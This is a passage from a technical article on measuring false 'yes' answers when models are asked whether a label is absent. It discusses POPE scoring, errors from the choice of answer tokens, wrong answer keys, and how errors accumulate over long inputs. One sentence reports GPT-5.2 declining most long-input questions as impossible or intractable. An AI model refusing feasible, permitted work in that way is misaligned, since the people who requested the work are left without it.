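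Model A answers "yes" for four in ten absent labels and model B for none, yet both have a macro-F1 of about 0.82. Model A has the higher accuracy, at 94.2% against 91%. It also has the higher F1 for "yes", the main score in POPE, on which model B ties with the program that reads nothing.

The mix of questions causes much of this. If each model kept its recall and false-yes rate but answered 50 questions of each kind, model A's macro-F1 would fall to 0.78 and model B's would rise to 0.95. The program that always answers "yes" would score 0.333. Recall and the false-yes rate don't change with the mix, which is a good reason to report both. The false-yes rate alone is not enough, because a model can bring it to zero by always answering "no".

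Ten absent labels are also too few for a reliable estimate. A model with an underlying false-yes rate of 20% has an 11% chance of answering ten independent questions about absent labels without a false yes, and would then score the same as model B on this measure.

The yes rate can be calculated without an answer key, but it is easy to misread. In the example, 90% of the correct answers are "yes", so model A's 92.2% looks better calibrated than model B's 81%. On a balanced set, the yes rate is the average of recall and the false-yes rate, and a large rise is usually a bad sign. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that after a first version of additional training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes rate on adversarial POPE questions rose from 0.430 to 0.863 and its accuracy fell from 0.818 to 0.610. These figures imply that the false-yes rate rose from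 about 11% to about 75%.

A yes rate near one half is less informative, because false yeses and missed objects can offset each other. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 51.5% of the adversarial questions, close to the ideal 50%, even though it gave a false yes for 20% of the absent objects and missed 17% of the present ones.

### Reading "yes" or "no" from the output

These scores are meaningless if the evaluation program misreads the answers. An October 2026 audit by Jayakumar and Thilak, *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that this can happen without any visible sign. They had tried to reproduce a published POPE result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their baseline came out higher than the ones they planned to compare it with.

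Before a model produces a word, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. An evaluation program can therefore compare the scores of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the generated text. But the vocabulary contains several versions of each word, which differ in capitalisation and in whether they start with a space. One simple method compares only the lower-case versions without a space. Jayakumar and Thilak checked 9,000 questions and found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always produced the capitalised versions with a space in front, rather than either of the tokens this method compares.

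The researchers then read the same answers with a method that covers all eight versions, four for "yes" and four for "no". On the adversarial questions, the two-token method gave an F1 of 0.7608 and a yes rate of 0.760, while the eight-token method gave 0.8221 and 0.452. The number of false yeses was 842 out of 1,500 with the first method and 182 with the second. The other versions of POPE showed the same pattern:

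| Choice of absent objects | F1, two tokens | F1, eight tokens | False-yes rate, two tokens | False-yes rate, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.840 | 0.871 | 33% | 3% |
| Popular | 0.796 | 0.850 | 45% | 7% |
| Adversarial | 0.761 | 0.822 | 56% | 12% |

On the adversarial questions, the F1 scores differ by 6 points and the false-yes rates by 44 points. The two-token method never changed a "yes" to a "no", but it scored 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". Of these, 660 were about absent objects and became false yeses. The other 264 were about objects that were present, so the misreading made wrong answers right and raised recall from 0.783 to 0.959, which offset much of the drop in F1 from the false yeses.

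When the researchers applied LLaVA's eight token numbers to LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL, whose vocabularies number their tokens differently, the F1 was 0.00. Searching the generated text for the first "yes" or "no" worked for most models. For InstructBLIP, however, it gave 0.6667 on all three versions, the same score as always answering "yes", because the searched text did not begin with the model's answer. Looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary gave scores between 0.80 and 0.92 for all five models.

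It is unclear how many published results have this problem. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report improvements for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and none states its method for reading the answers. Five of the six report gains on the adversarial questions smaller than the 6.13 points that the reading method alone can produce. The papers' starting scores for the same model range from 73.54 to 82.07. Other differences, such as the prompt or the model's numerical precision, could explain that spread, and the audit does not show that any of the improvements is false. Its main run used a compressed version of a single model, so the size of the effect may differ in other setups.

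Jayakumar and Thilak recommend that researchers record the token and text the model generated for each question, check which tokens appear under the exact prompt, and publish the individual answers. These records would also show how many replies were neither "yes" nor "no". Pham and Schott found 417 such replies from mPLUG-Owl, and 66 from InstructBLIP among 91,912 answers. The numbers are small, but counting such replies about absent labels as false yeses would overstate the hallucination.

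## When the answer key is wrong about absence

The scores described so far treat the answer key as correct. Suppose annotators overlook the only angry post among 500 and so record anger as absent in the key. A model that finds the post and answers "yes" is marked as giving a false yes, while a model that also overlooks it gets a point. A "yes" in the key is usually less sensitive to labelling errors. If annotators labelled 25 posts as angry, several of those labels could be wrong without changing the answer.

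The risk grows with the number of posts, by the same rule as the Chevalier's dice. Suppose that 0.2% of the posts without a label should have had it, and that these misses are independent. A key that declares the label absent from N posts is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.998^N:

| Posts in the sample | Chance that "absent" is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

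These percentages are also the false-yes rates that a perfect model would get. Its results would seem to worsen as the samples grew, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of input length. Removing every angry post from a collection before drawing samples doesn't solve this, because the researcher can remove only the posts that annotators labelled as angry.

Misses are often not independent. An annotator who overlooks the anger in a joke will probably overlook it in every copy. If the 500 posts were 100 jokes in five copies each, the chance of a wrong key would be 18% rather than 63%. The miss rate can also differ between sources. If half the samples came from a source with a miss rate of 0.4% and half from a source with no misses, the average would still be 0.2%, but only 43% of the keys would be wrong.

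Some annotators also call a comment hateful much more readily than others, so Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, estimate a separate threshold for each annotator. Each annotator received 26 comments, and one with a high threshold could miss several hateful comments in that batch. These misses matter most if the batch ends up in the same sample, which is unlikely when comments are drawn at random from a large collection.

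### Relabelled photographs

The clearest evidence about wrong answer keys comes from POPE, the test of absent objects in photos. For *RePOPE*, by Neuhaus and Hein, two people rechecked all 500 photos and jointly labeled each object as present, absent or ambiguous.

| Original key | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in every version) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
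| "No", popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all versions | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" keys involved something similar or related, such as a scooter that annotators had marked as a motorcycle or parsley they had marked as broccoli. The wrong "no" keys involved objects that are easy to miss, including people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

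Each POPE question is about one photo, so there are few places to miss an object, and one mistaken mark can be enough to produce a wrong "yes". This may explain why the "yes" keys were wrong more than five times as often, even if absence is the more fragile claim. For questions about an album, "no" keys become riskier. With independent errors at the 1.7% rate, a key that declares an object absent from 40 photos would be wrong about half the time. A "yes" key would become safer with each additional photo in which annotators had marked the object.

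Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong keys, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows the number of false yeses for three of these models before and after the correction. The ranks are based on F1 averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | F1 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 22 → 45 | 74 → 73 | 132 → 114 | 2nd → 3rd |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 → 111 | 229 → 216 | 361 → 317 | 1st → 10th |
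| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 33 | 68 → 62 | 112 → 85 | 12th → 2nd |

Correcting the answer key nearly doubled the false yeses for most models on the random version, because about 140 questions marked "yes" should have been marked "no". A model that mistook a scooter for a motorcycle had been getting credit for its answer, which now counted as a false yes. All three versions contain these questions, so each model gained the same number of false yeses in each.

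The correction removed few false yeses from the random version, because nearly all of that version's "no" keys were right. In the adversarial version, it changed about 33 "no" keys to "yes" and dropped about 110 questions as ambiguous, which removed many of the models' supposed false yeses. For Ovis2-8B, the counts imply that the correction added at least 23 false yeses to each version and removed at least 41 from the adversarial one.

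The F1 rankings changed mainly because of the wrong "yes" keys. InternVL2.5-78B is more cautious than InternVL2.5-26B, and under the original key it averaged 254 false noes, compared with 98 for the 26B model. Many of these were about objects that were absent or doubtful. After the correction, the averages were 78 and 12. The 78B model's F1 rose from 88.7 to 94.1, while the 26B model's rose from 90.1 to 91.3. Their average numbers of false yeses hardly changed.

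### Labels that depend on judgement

A second look can usually settle whether there is a carrot in the coleslaw, but is less likely to settle whether a tweet expresses trust. The emotion labels in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues come from a dataset that Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) describe in *SemEval-2018 Task 1*. They asked seven people to judge most tweets, and labeled a tweet with every emotion that at least two of the seven chose. They adopted this rule, which they call "somewhat generous", to keep subtle cases that a stricter rule would discard, but it still leaves out any emotion that only one person chose.

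Answer keys are probably often wrong about absence. Mohammad and Kiritchenko report in *Understanding Emotions* that annotators chose trust in 4.8% of their responses, or about 0.34 votes per tweet if every tweet had seven annotators. Only 5.0% of tweets received the trust label, and only 0.8% had three or more votes for it, so the labelled tweets account for at most 0.14 of those 0.34 votes. The rest must be lone votes, so roughly a fifth of all tweets had exactly one annotator who chose trust. About 60% of random samples of ten tweets would have no trust label, but only about 5% would have no votes for trust.

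A lone vote may be a mistake. The researchers excluded people who got more than 30% of the test questions wrong, so some careless answers may remain. But if a model answers "yes" because of a tweet in which one of the seven people saw trust, it seems harsh to call the answer a hallucination.

Mohammad and Kiritchenko also describe a stricter version of the labels, which requires three votes out of seven instead of two. It reduces the share of tweets labelled with disgust from 36.6% to 25.4%, and with trust from 5.0% to 0.8%. In random samples of 100 tweets, trust would be absent less than 1% of the time under the two-vote rule and about 45% of the time under the three-vote rule. Answering "yes" when asked whether a sample contains trust can therefore be correct under the two-vote rule and a false yes under the three-vote rule.

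Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether an emotion applied, averaged over the eleven emotions and "neutral". Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most emotions don't apply to most tweets. Two people who each assigned trust at random to 4.8% of tweets would agree 91% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.40 for anger, fear, joy and sadness but 0.21 across all twelve categories, so the other eight averaged little more than 0.1. A label marking anger as absent therefore deserves more confidence than one marking trust as absent.

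Part of the difficulty is that the annotators were given explanations of the emotions and the models were not. Under the annotators' instructions, disgust includes dislike and disinterest, and trust includes liking and admiration. The prompt that Shi and colleagues gave the models lists only the names of the emotions. When Qwen-3.5-397B found no explicit disgust in the example discussed earlier, it may have been right by the ordinary meaning of the word, though wrong by the annotators' definition.

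The overlap between anger and disgust adds to the problem. More than half of the angry tweets are also labeled disgust, and more than half of the disgust tweets are also labeled anger, so the samples in which disgust is the adversarial choice are the most likely to have a disgust label that was missed or outvoted. Adversarial questions test a model best, but in the photos too, they have far more ambiguous "no" keys than random ones.

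### Other ways of counting votes

The benchmark's datasets on hate speech and offensive language each use a different rule:

| Dataset | Who judged each tweet | Votes needed for the label | Votes that leave the label off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | usually seven people | two of seven | one person sees trust |
| Type of hate speech | five people | two of five | one person sees hate based on religion |
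| Offensive language | two people, plus a third if they disagree | a majority | one of three people sees an offence |
| Hate speech | at least three crowd workers and two experts | two of three, with the crowd as one vote | every crowd worker sees hate but neither expert does |

The types of hate speech come from the corpus by Sachdeva and colleagues. *SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-vote rule and discarded the few tweets that ended up with more than one label, so the answer key to "Does any entry contain multiple types of hate speech?" is always "no". But a tweet that attacks people for both their race and their religion can still be in the dataset if only one annotator noticed the attack on religion.

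*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports a kappa of 0.83 on whether a tweet is offensive, based on only 21 trial tweets. In the full dataset, the first two annotators agreed about 60% of the time, although agreement here also required them to give the same type and target of offence.

The fourth dataset, from *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), counts only hate speech against women or immigrants. A tweet attacking disabled people would be labelled "not hateful", and the benchmark's prompt doesn't mention this restriction. The restriction rarely affects the benchmark's answer keys, because about 42% of the English tweets are hateful and nearly every sample contains some. It would matter if a researcher removed all the labelled hate speech and then asked whether any remained.

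### Repairing the key

The easiest way to correct the answer key is to check only the disputed answers. When a model answers "yes" about a supposedly absent label, the researcher asks it to identify a post that supports the answer, and people check whether the label applies to that post. With 500 posts, this could replace 500 judgements with one. The method doesn't work if the answer format allows only "yes" or "no".

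Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a similar method on 640 examples from four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answers. They sided with the models in just under half of these cases. The resulting label error rates ranged from 6% to 21% across the datasets. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and a smaller model trained for the task fell from second to eighth out of nine. The experts' initial agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49, but it rose to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements.

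This method favours the models, because nobody rechecks the examples where they agree with the label. If annotators and models make the same mistake, the mistake stays in the answer key. For existence questions, checking only the false yeses can lower the measured false-yes rate but never raise it. A fairer check would include some "no" answers, but confirming one means reading every post in the sample.

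Another option is to mark doubtful questions as ambiguous and leave them out, as Neuhaus and Hein did. This makes the test smaller and probably easier, since it removes more adversarial questions than any other kind. A test about emotions could shrink far more. If a single vote for trust made a sample ambiguous, only about 5% of ten-tweet samples would still count as clear absences, and almost no 100-tweet samples would.

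Keeping these questions would be less wasteful. Researchers could report two false-yes rates, one for samples where no annotator chose the label and one for samples where at least one did. They would need the individual votes to do this, which is another reason to publish them. Sachdeva and colleagues favour datasets that keep every annotator's answer because they see disagreement as information rather than noise.

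Researchers can also construct data so that the key doesn't depend on annotators. They might plant angry posts among bus timetables, or generate documents from a known database. If they leave the angry posts out, anger is almost certainly absent. But timetables are much less natural than tweets, and a model that never finds anger in them might still find it in sarcastic posts about late buses. Asking a language model to write realistic posts without anger would reintroduce some doubt, because someone would have to check that it had succeeded. The key is most reliable when a program can test for the label directly, for example by checking whether any post mentions a particular name, but then the question no longer tests whether a model can recognise an emotion.

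## How errors on single items add up across a dataset

A model's mistake on one post can make its answer about the whole dataset wrong, just as one missed post can make an answer key wrong about absence. Suppose a model reads 500 posts, none of them angry, judges each one separately, and answers "yes" if it judges any of them angry. A single *false alarm*, a post that the model wrongly judges to carry the label, then makes it answer "yes" incorrectly, even if the other 499 judgements are right.

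### One judgement per item

Let f be the chance of a false alarm on a post without the label. If the judgements are independent, the rule from the Chevalier's dice gives the false-yes rate for an absent label:

1 − (1 − f)^N

| False-alarm chance f | 10 posts | 100 posts | 500 posts | 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

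A judge that is right about 99% of such posts will still almost always give a false yes on a dataset of 500 posts. To keep the false-yes rate under 5% with 1,000 posts, f has to be about 0.005% or lower, which is one false alarm in 20,000 posts. As long as f × N is small, the false-yes rate is roughly f × N, so keeping the same rate on a dataset ten times as large requires an f about one tenth as large.

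Misses, by contrast, matter less when there are more supporting items. If the model overlooks each supporting item with probability m, it overlooks all k of them with probability m^k. When m is 20%, that probability is 20% for one supporting item, 4% for two and 0.03% for five. A label that applies to 1% of posts has about one supporting item in 100 posts and ten in 1,000, so the model is more likely to correctly answer "yes" as the dataset grows. Both effects make "yes" more likely in large datasets, whether or not it is correct.

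False alarms can also hide misses. Suppose one post among 500 is angry, m is 20% and f is 1%. The model overlooks the angry post one time in five, but it answers "no" only about 0.1% of the time, because it nearly always flags some other post. Its recall therefore looks close to perfect, even though in a fifth of its correct "yes" answers it flagged only posts that aren't angry.

### The number of items matters more than their length

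In this model, more posts always mean more chances for error, while longer posts do harm only if they make each judgement less reliable. The counting tests by Chen and colleagues fit that pattern. All sixteen models did noticeably worse above 200 items and nearly collapsed beyond 1,000, with success rates below 20% at 2,000.

To separate the effect of the number of items from that of text length, the researchers padded each item with irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green". This raised the average length from about 136 to 326 tokens per item, but success rates for a given number of items stayed broadly the same. Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1, measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with length was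 between −0.05 and 0.12, and was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

One wrong judgement usually spoils an exact count, as it does a "no" about an absent label. If every error spoiled the count, an error on one item in 1,250 would be enough to reduce success to 20% at 2,000 items. This makes the collapse less surprising, but the one-in-1,250 figure is not a measurement of f. Models also make mistakes when they add up correct labels, which matters much less for an existence question because combining labels with "or" involves no arithmetic.

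A more serious problem for the simple formula is that every model had judged these items correctly one at a time, so an error rate measured on single items would be close to zero and would predict almost no errors at any dataset size. The mistakes must come from handling many items together, so f itself probably rises with N. Researchers therefore can't use an f measured on single posts to predict how a model will do with 1,000 posts in one prompt.

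The errors are also spread unevenly across runs. In a version of the test where models had to write out a label for every item, Grok 4 Fast made at least one error in 22.4% of runs, with an average of 117 wrong labels per failed run. Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors in 13.4% of runs, but averaged only 5.5 per failed run. Long inputs probably account for many of the worst runs, so these figures reflect both an error rate that rises with input length and errors that occur in clusters.

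The false-yes rate on existence questions depends heavily on whether errors cluster in a few datasets. If f is 1% and each dataset has 500 posts, the model raises an average of five false alarms per dataset. If these errors are independent, the false-yes rate is 99%. If the model instead raises 100 false alarms in one dataset out of twenty and none in the others, the average is still five, but the false-yes rate is 5%. A researcher who knows only the average error per post cannot tell these cases apart.

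### Models do not treat all items alike

The simple model also assumes that a language model judges every item on the list. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026) gives good evidence that models often don't. The researchers gave fifteen models 2,000 items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. They then presented the same items in different orders, which cannot change the correct answer.

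Independent errors would hardly matter here. Even a judge that got 10% of the items wrong would name the wrong majority only about once in a billion tries, because errors in both directions largely cancel out. But every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick the gap was about 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority items came first. (In their earlier counting tests, the same researchers had shuffled items at random and seen little change, presumably because a random order spreads both labels through the list.)

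The reasoning traces of four models suggest why. Chen and colleagues searched the traces for item numbers and found that, for each model, most traces mentioned fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 items. They also read all 222 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of these, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling models to process every item did not consistently help. A model may take account of items it never mentions, so the traces are weaker evidence than the effect of order itself.

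If models skip items, a steady false-yes rate could be a bad sign. With 1,000 posts that lack the label and an f of 0.1%, a model that judges every post has a false-yes rate of 63%, while one that stops after 200 has a rate of 18%. The second model looks less prone to hallucination, but if one post at a random position did have the label, it would find that post at most 20% of the time.

### Wrong labels explain little of the decline on Oolong

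Oolong, the benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues, also asks about labels across a long list, for instance which one is most frequent. Its authors have since added newer models. These are some of the scores on the synthetic part, out of 100:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
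| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

If accumulated labelling errors explained the decline, supplying the correct labels should help most with long inputs. Supplying them produced small gains that were not consistently larger for long inputs, and Bertsch and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors are not the main reason for the decline.

That conclusion carries over only partly to existence questions. The researchers chose easy classification tasks and removed items that two other models both got wrong, so f was low by design. A model would have many more chances to go wrong with tweets about trust or disgust. A wrong label is also less likely to change the answer to most Oolong questions. If a model mislabels 2% of 500 messages, it will usually still name the most common label correctly, but at the same error rate it would almost certainly say yes when asked whether any message has a label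 that none of them has.

Some of the decline on long inputs comes from models running out of tokens or declining to answer, rather than from misjudging items. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, and in the rest it typically described the task as impossible or intractable. Of the questions it attempted, it got 52.8% right, compared with 44.5% for GPT-5, which attempted 83%.

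### One pass or every pair

Existence questions are among the easier questions to ask about a whole dataset, if difficulty is measured by the number of judgements they need. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) define *corpus task complexity* as how fast the number of small judgements a task needs grows with the size of the collection. They imagine an oracle that can answer any question about a short piece of text, and ask how many times the best procedure must consult it.

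An existence question needs at most one call per post, or 100 calls for 100 posts. Finding all contradictions between 100 claims may require checking every pair of claims, because a contradiction involves two. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

If f is 0.01%, a check of 100 single posts gives a false yes about 1% of the time. If a researcher instead asks whether any two of the 100 posts contradict each other, the model has to check 4,950 pairs. With the same error rate on each pair, the false-yes rate is about 39%.

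Singhal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks and tested it on inputs from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Tasks | Average score at 2,000 tokens | Average score at 32,000 tokens | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks that need a fixed number of passes | 0.910 | 0.788 | 13% |
| 10 tasks of higher complexity, mostly pairwise | 0.851 | 0.511 | 40% |

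Ten of the twelve simpler tasks lost less than 0.1, so the other two must have lost at least 0.23 on average. Existence questions belong with the simpler tasks, but none of the twelve tests whether a model can tell that a label is absent. Several require the model to find a passage that is present, so a model that always treats its target as present would do well on those.

Another of their experiments is closer to separate judgements. The researchers changed the model's attention mechanism, the part that lets it relate words to one another, so that it processed each document without access to the others. Only the question and answer could draw on all of them. This barely reduced performance on the simpler tasks. On the complex ones, the average performance loss grew from 26.9% at 2,000 tokens to 65.9% at 32,000. A model apparently doesn't need to compare items to answer one-pass questions,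 so it is reasonable to split such a question into separate judgements.

### Telling the explanations apart

In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the strongest models' pooled yes/no scores fell only slightly as samples grew to 1,000 posts. A low false-yes rate at that size would be surprising if the models judged each post independently. To keep the rate at 10%, a model could wrongly flag only about one post in 9,500, even though pairs of annotators disagree about these emotions 17% of the time. Either the false-yes rate is much higher than the pooled scores suggest, or the models are not judging each post independently.

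Results for absent labels alone, at several sizes, would help to settle this. The simple model makes a definite prediction from a single measurement. If the false-yes rate is 2% with 10 posts, it should be about 18% with 100 and 87% with 1,000. A steeper rise would suggest that individual judgements get worse in long lists. A flatter one could have several causes, so researchers would also need datasets with exactly one supporting item, placed at different positions:

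| How the model answers | No supporting item, growing dataset | One supporting item, growing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every post independently, with constant f | false yeses rise along the predicted curve | "yes" becomes more common, often because of other posts |
| Reads mainly the early posts | false yeses level off | misses increase, especially for late items |
| Goes by an overall impression | little change | misses increase at every position |
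| Guesses from how common the label usually is | little change, but large differences between labels | about the same answers as without the item |

Researchers could also take a post that is easily mistaken for an angry one, such as "Oh great, rain again", and move it around a dataset without angry posts. If the judgements are independent, its position makes no difference.

Few studies report anything like this, and the nearest example involves literal text. In a small test, *TimeStampEval* (2025) asked models to locate passages from the US House transcript of 12 June 2025 but gave them the previous day's transcript. Most models correctly reported that the passages were missing. With 18 attempts per length, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors on passages of one to three sentences, but gave a false location for two five-sentence passages (11.1%) and three ten-sentence passages (16.7%).

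This is the right kind of measurement for labels too, but the test varied the length of the missing passage rather than the length of the transcript, so it cannot show whether errors accumulate. An exact sentence is also much easier to rule out than an emotion. When f is very close to zero, even the simple model predicts few false yeses in a long document.

### Labelling items one at a time

The most direct fix is to have the model judge each post separately. A program sends each post in its own request, asks whether the post is angry, and combines the answers with "or". The model can then no longer skip the middle of the list, and the order of the posts no longer matters.

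Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe a general way to find everything in a collection that meets a condition. A system can split the collection into chunks, search each chunk, and take the union of the results. For an existence question, the answer is "yes" if the union contains anything. The method gives the correct answer however the system splits the collection, provided each judgement is right and needs only one chunk.

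False alarms still add up when each post is labelled separately. The formula applies better in this case, because the judgements are closer to independent. A model that wrongly flags 1% of single posts will still give a false yes for nearly every absent label in a dataset of 500. Separate labelling could even raise the false-yes rate in some cases, because a model that used to ignore most of the list would now judge all of it.

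The measured results are encouraging, but most come from Oolong, where the questions concern counts and comparisons. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, tested a system in which one model writes a script that hands entries, singly or in groups, to separate copies of the model. Each copy has its own tools and sees only its share of the work, and the script combines their results. These are the scores on 199 Oolong questions, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The first three come from earlier work by other researchers:

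| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input in one prompt | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Code that calls the model on slices, without other tools | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| A single coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Script with separate agents | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Script with separate agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

According to Lumer and Paul, the single coding agent does worse because it replaces judgement with pattern matching, such as searching for certain words. A word search would be a poor way to find anger, since someone can be furious without using the word. Separate agents still scored lower as length increased. With GPT-5, the score fell from 100% at 1,000 tokens to 66.7% at 4 million, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 93.8% to 76.7%, although each length had only 14 to 16 questions.

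*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) isolates the effect of the extra calls. Its method stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it. On a set of Oolong questions with 131,000 tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 44 with an ordinary prompt to between 56 and 58 when the code could also call a model on pieces of the text. Without those calls, the same environment scored 36, because code can keep track of the posts but a model still has to read them. On a version that requires comparisons between pairs of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to between 58 and 76 with the calls.

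*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the running totals outside the model's own reasoning. An extractor picks out the relevant records, and a small data structure updates as they arrive. On 1,200 Oolong tasks, the method reached 91.1% with a Qwen model and 99.3% with a Gemma model. On a separate set of 174 matched tasks, it beat direct answers from the full text by 63.2 and 56.3 percentage points. These results suggest that models can often extract the right information from individual records but fail to combine it.

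Splitting the work can also make a good model worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication of Zhang and colleagues' method, found that the method raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on Oolong from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. When the sub-calls could make further calls, the scores fell to 33.7% and 55.0%, respectively. The replication attributes the declines to formatting errors and redundant loops.

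Accuracy also depends on how a system carries information between pieces of the dataset. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on *CorpusQA*, a benchmark of questions about large document collections. They compared direct answers with a "memory agent" that reads one chunk at a time and keeps updating a fixed-size summary. Direct answers were right 80.2% of the time at 128,000 tokens and 50.7% at 1 million, compared with 67.6% and 45.0% for the memory agent. A summary can lose a detail that matters later, such as the only angry post. For an existence question, a program can avoid this by storing a "yes" or "no" for each post, which takes very little space.

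### Quotations and second checks

A model can also support a "yes" by quoting the post it relies on. A program can then check that the quotation occurs in the dataset, which catches any answer based on an invented post but not one based on a real post with the wrong label. If the model quotes "Oh great, rain again" as an example of anger, the text matches, but somebody still has to judge whether the post expresses anger.

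That second judgement can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a checker sees each flagged post without knowing why the first judge chose it, and has the same error rates. A false alarm survives only if both judges make the same mistake, so f becomes f². With f at 1%, that is 0.01%, and the false-yes rate for 500 posts drops from 99% to 5%. But a supporting post must now pass twice, so m becomes 1 − (1 − m)², which raises a miss rate of 20% to 36%.

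Another option is to answer "yes" only when the model flags at least two posts. The table compares the three procedures for 500 posts, with m at 20%. The last two columns give the chance that the procedure accepts too few genuine supporting items for a "yes", ignoring any false alarms that would produce a "yes" anyway.

| Procedure | False-yes rate, f = 1% | False-yes rate, f = 0.1% | Missed, one supporting item | Missed, three supporting items |
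|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement per post | 99% | 39% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Independent second check | 5% | 0.05% | 36% | 5% |
| At least two flagged posts | 96% | 9% | 100% | 10% |

Requiring two posts helps little when false alarms are common. It also changes the question, since one angry post is enough to make "yes" correct. It may still suit a researcher who wants to know whether a label applies to more than a stray post. The second check is usually better, especially when a label has several supporting items.

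The calculation depends heavily on the two judgements being independent, which they probably aren't if the same model makes both. A model that misreads a sarcastic post once will probably misread it again. If the checker accepts one false alarm in ten rather than one in a hundred, f falls only from 1% to 0.1%, and the false-yes rate for 500 posts is 39% instead of 5%. If it accepts half of them, the rate is 92%. A different model or a person would probably be a better checker than a second call to the same model with the same prompt.

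It also matters which posts the checker sees. Suppose that one post among 500 is angry, f is 1%, and the model quotes one flagged post at random. The flagged posts include about five false alarms as well as the real example. After the check, the procedure answers "yes" only about 14% of the time. A model that quotes its most convincing example would do better, but checking every flagged post is safer.

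Zhu and colleagues built the answer key for their benchmark this way, using a model and then people. The model judged each combination of question and text chunk, which removed many clear negatives, and annotators verified the remaining cases. They had to revise only about 10% of the model's labels. That is accurate enough to help build an answer key, but not to answer an existence question without the human check. If a model flags 20 posts out of 1,000 and two of those flags are wrong, f is only about 0.2%, but the same f would give a false yes for 86% of absent labels in datasets of 1,000 posts.

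Filtering the items before the model judges them leaves fewer chances for error and saves money. If a search program passes on only the 20 most promising posts, the model can raise false alarms only on those 20, though they are likely to be the most misleading ones. However, the later checks will miss any supporting item that the filter discards. Zhu and colleagues therefore let their system keep discarded text and return to it if the filter seems too strict. They report that its evidence recall, the share of relevant passages it finds, is up to five times that of other search-based and agent methods.

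Telling the model to be more careful is easier than any of this, but it can increase misses. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested prompts that warn models not to make things up. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 remained largely consistent under ordinary prompts. With the warning, ChatGPT-5-mini began to fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of the text once the input filled more than 60% of the model's capacity. Such a warning could lower the false-yes rate on an existence question but also make the model less able to find a single supporting item, so any test of it needs both datasets with no supporting item and datasets with only one.

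## Confirming that a label is absent and noticing that something was left out

Absence detection includes both confirming that a dataset contains no angry post and noticing that someone has deleted one. Much of the research on absence in text concerns the second task, omission detection.

Suppose an assistant copies the ten posts from the opening example but leaves out post 7, the furious one about the bus. A researcher gives a model the nine-post copy and asks whether any post expresses anger. The correct answer to this existence question is "no", so a wrong answer is a false yes. The researcher then adds the original list and tests omission detection by asking what the assistant left out. The correct answer is post 7, but a model that overlooks the gap answers that nothing is missing.

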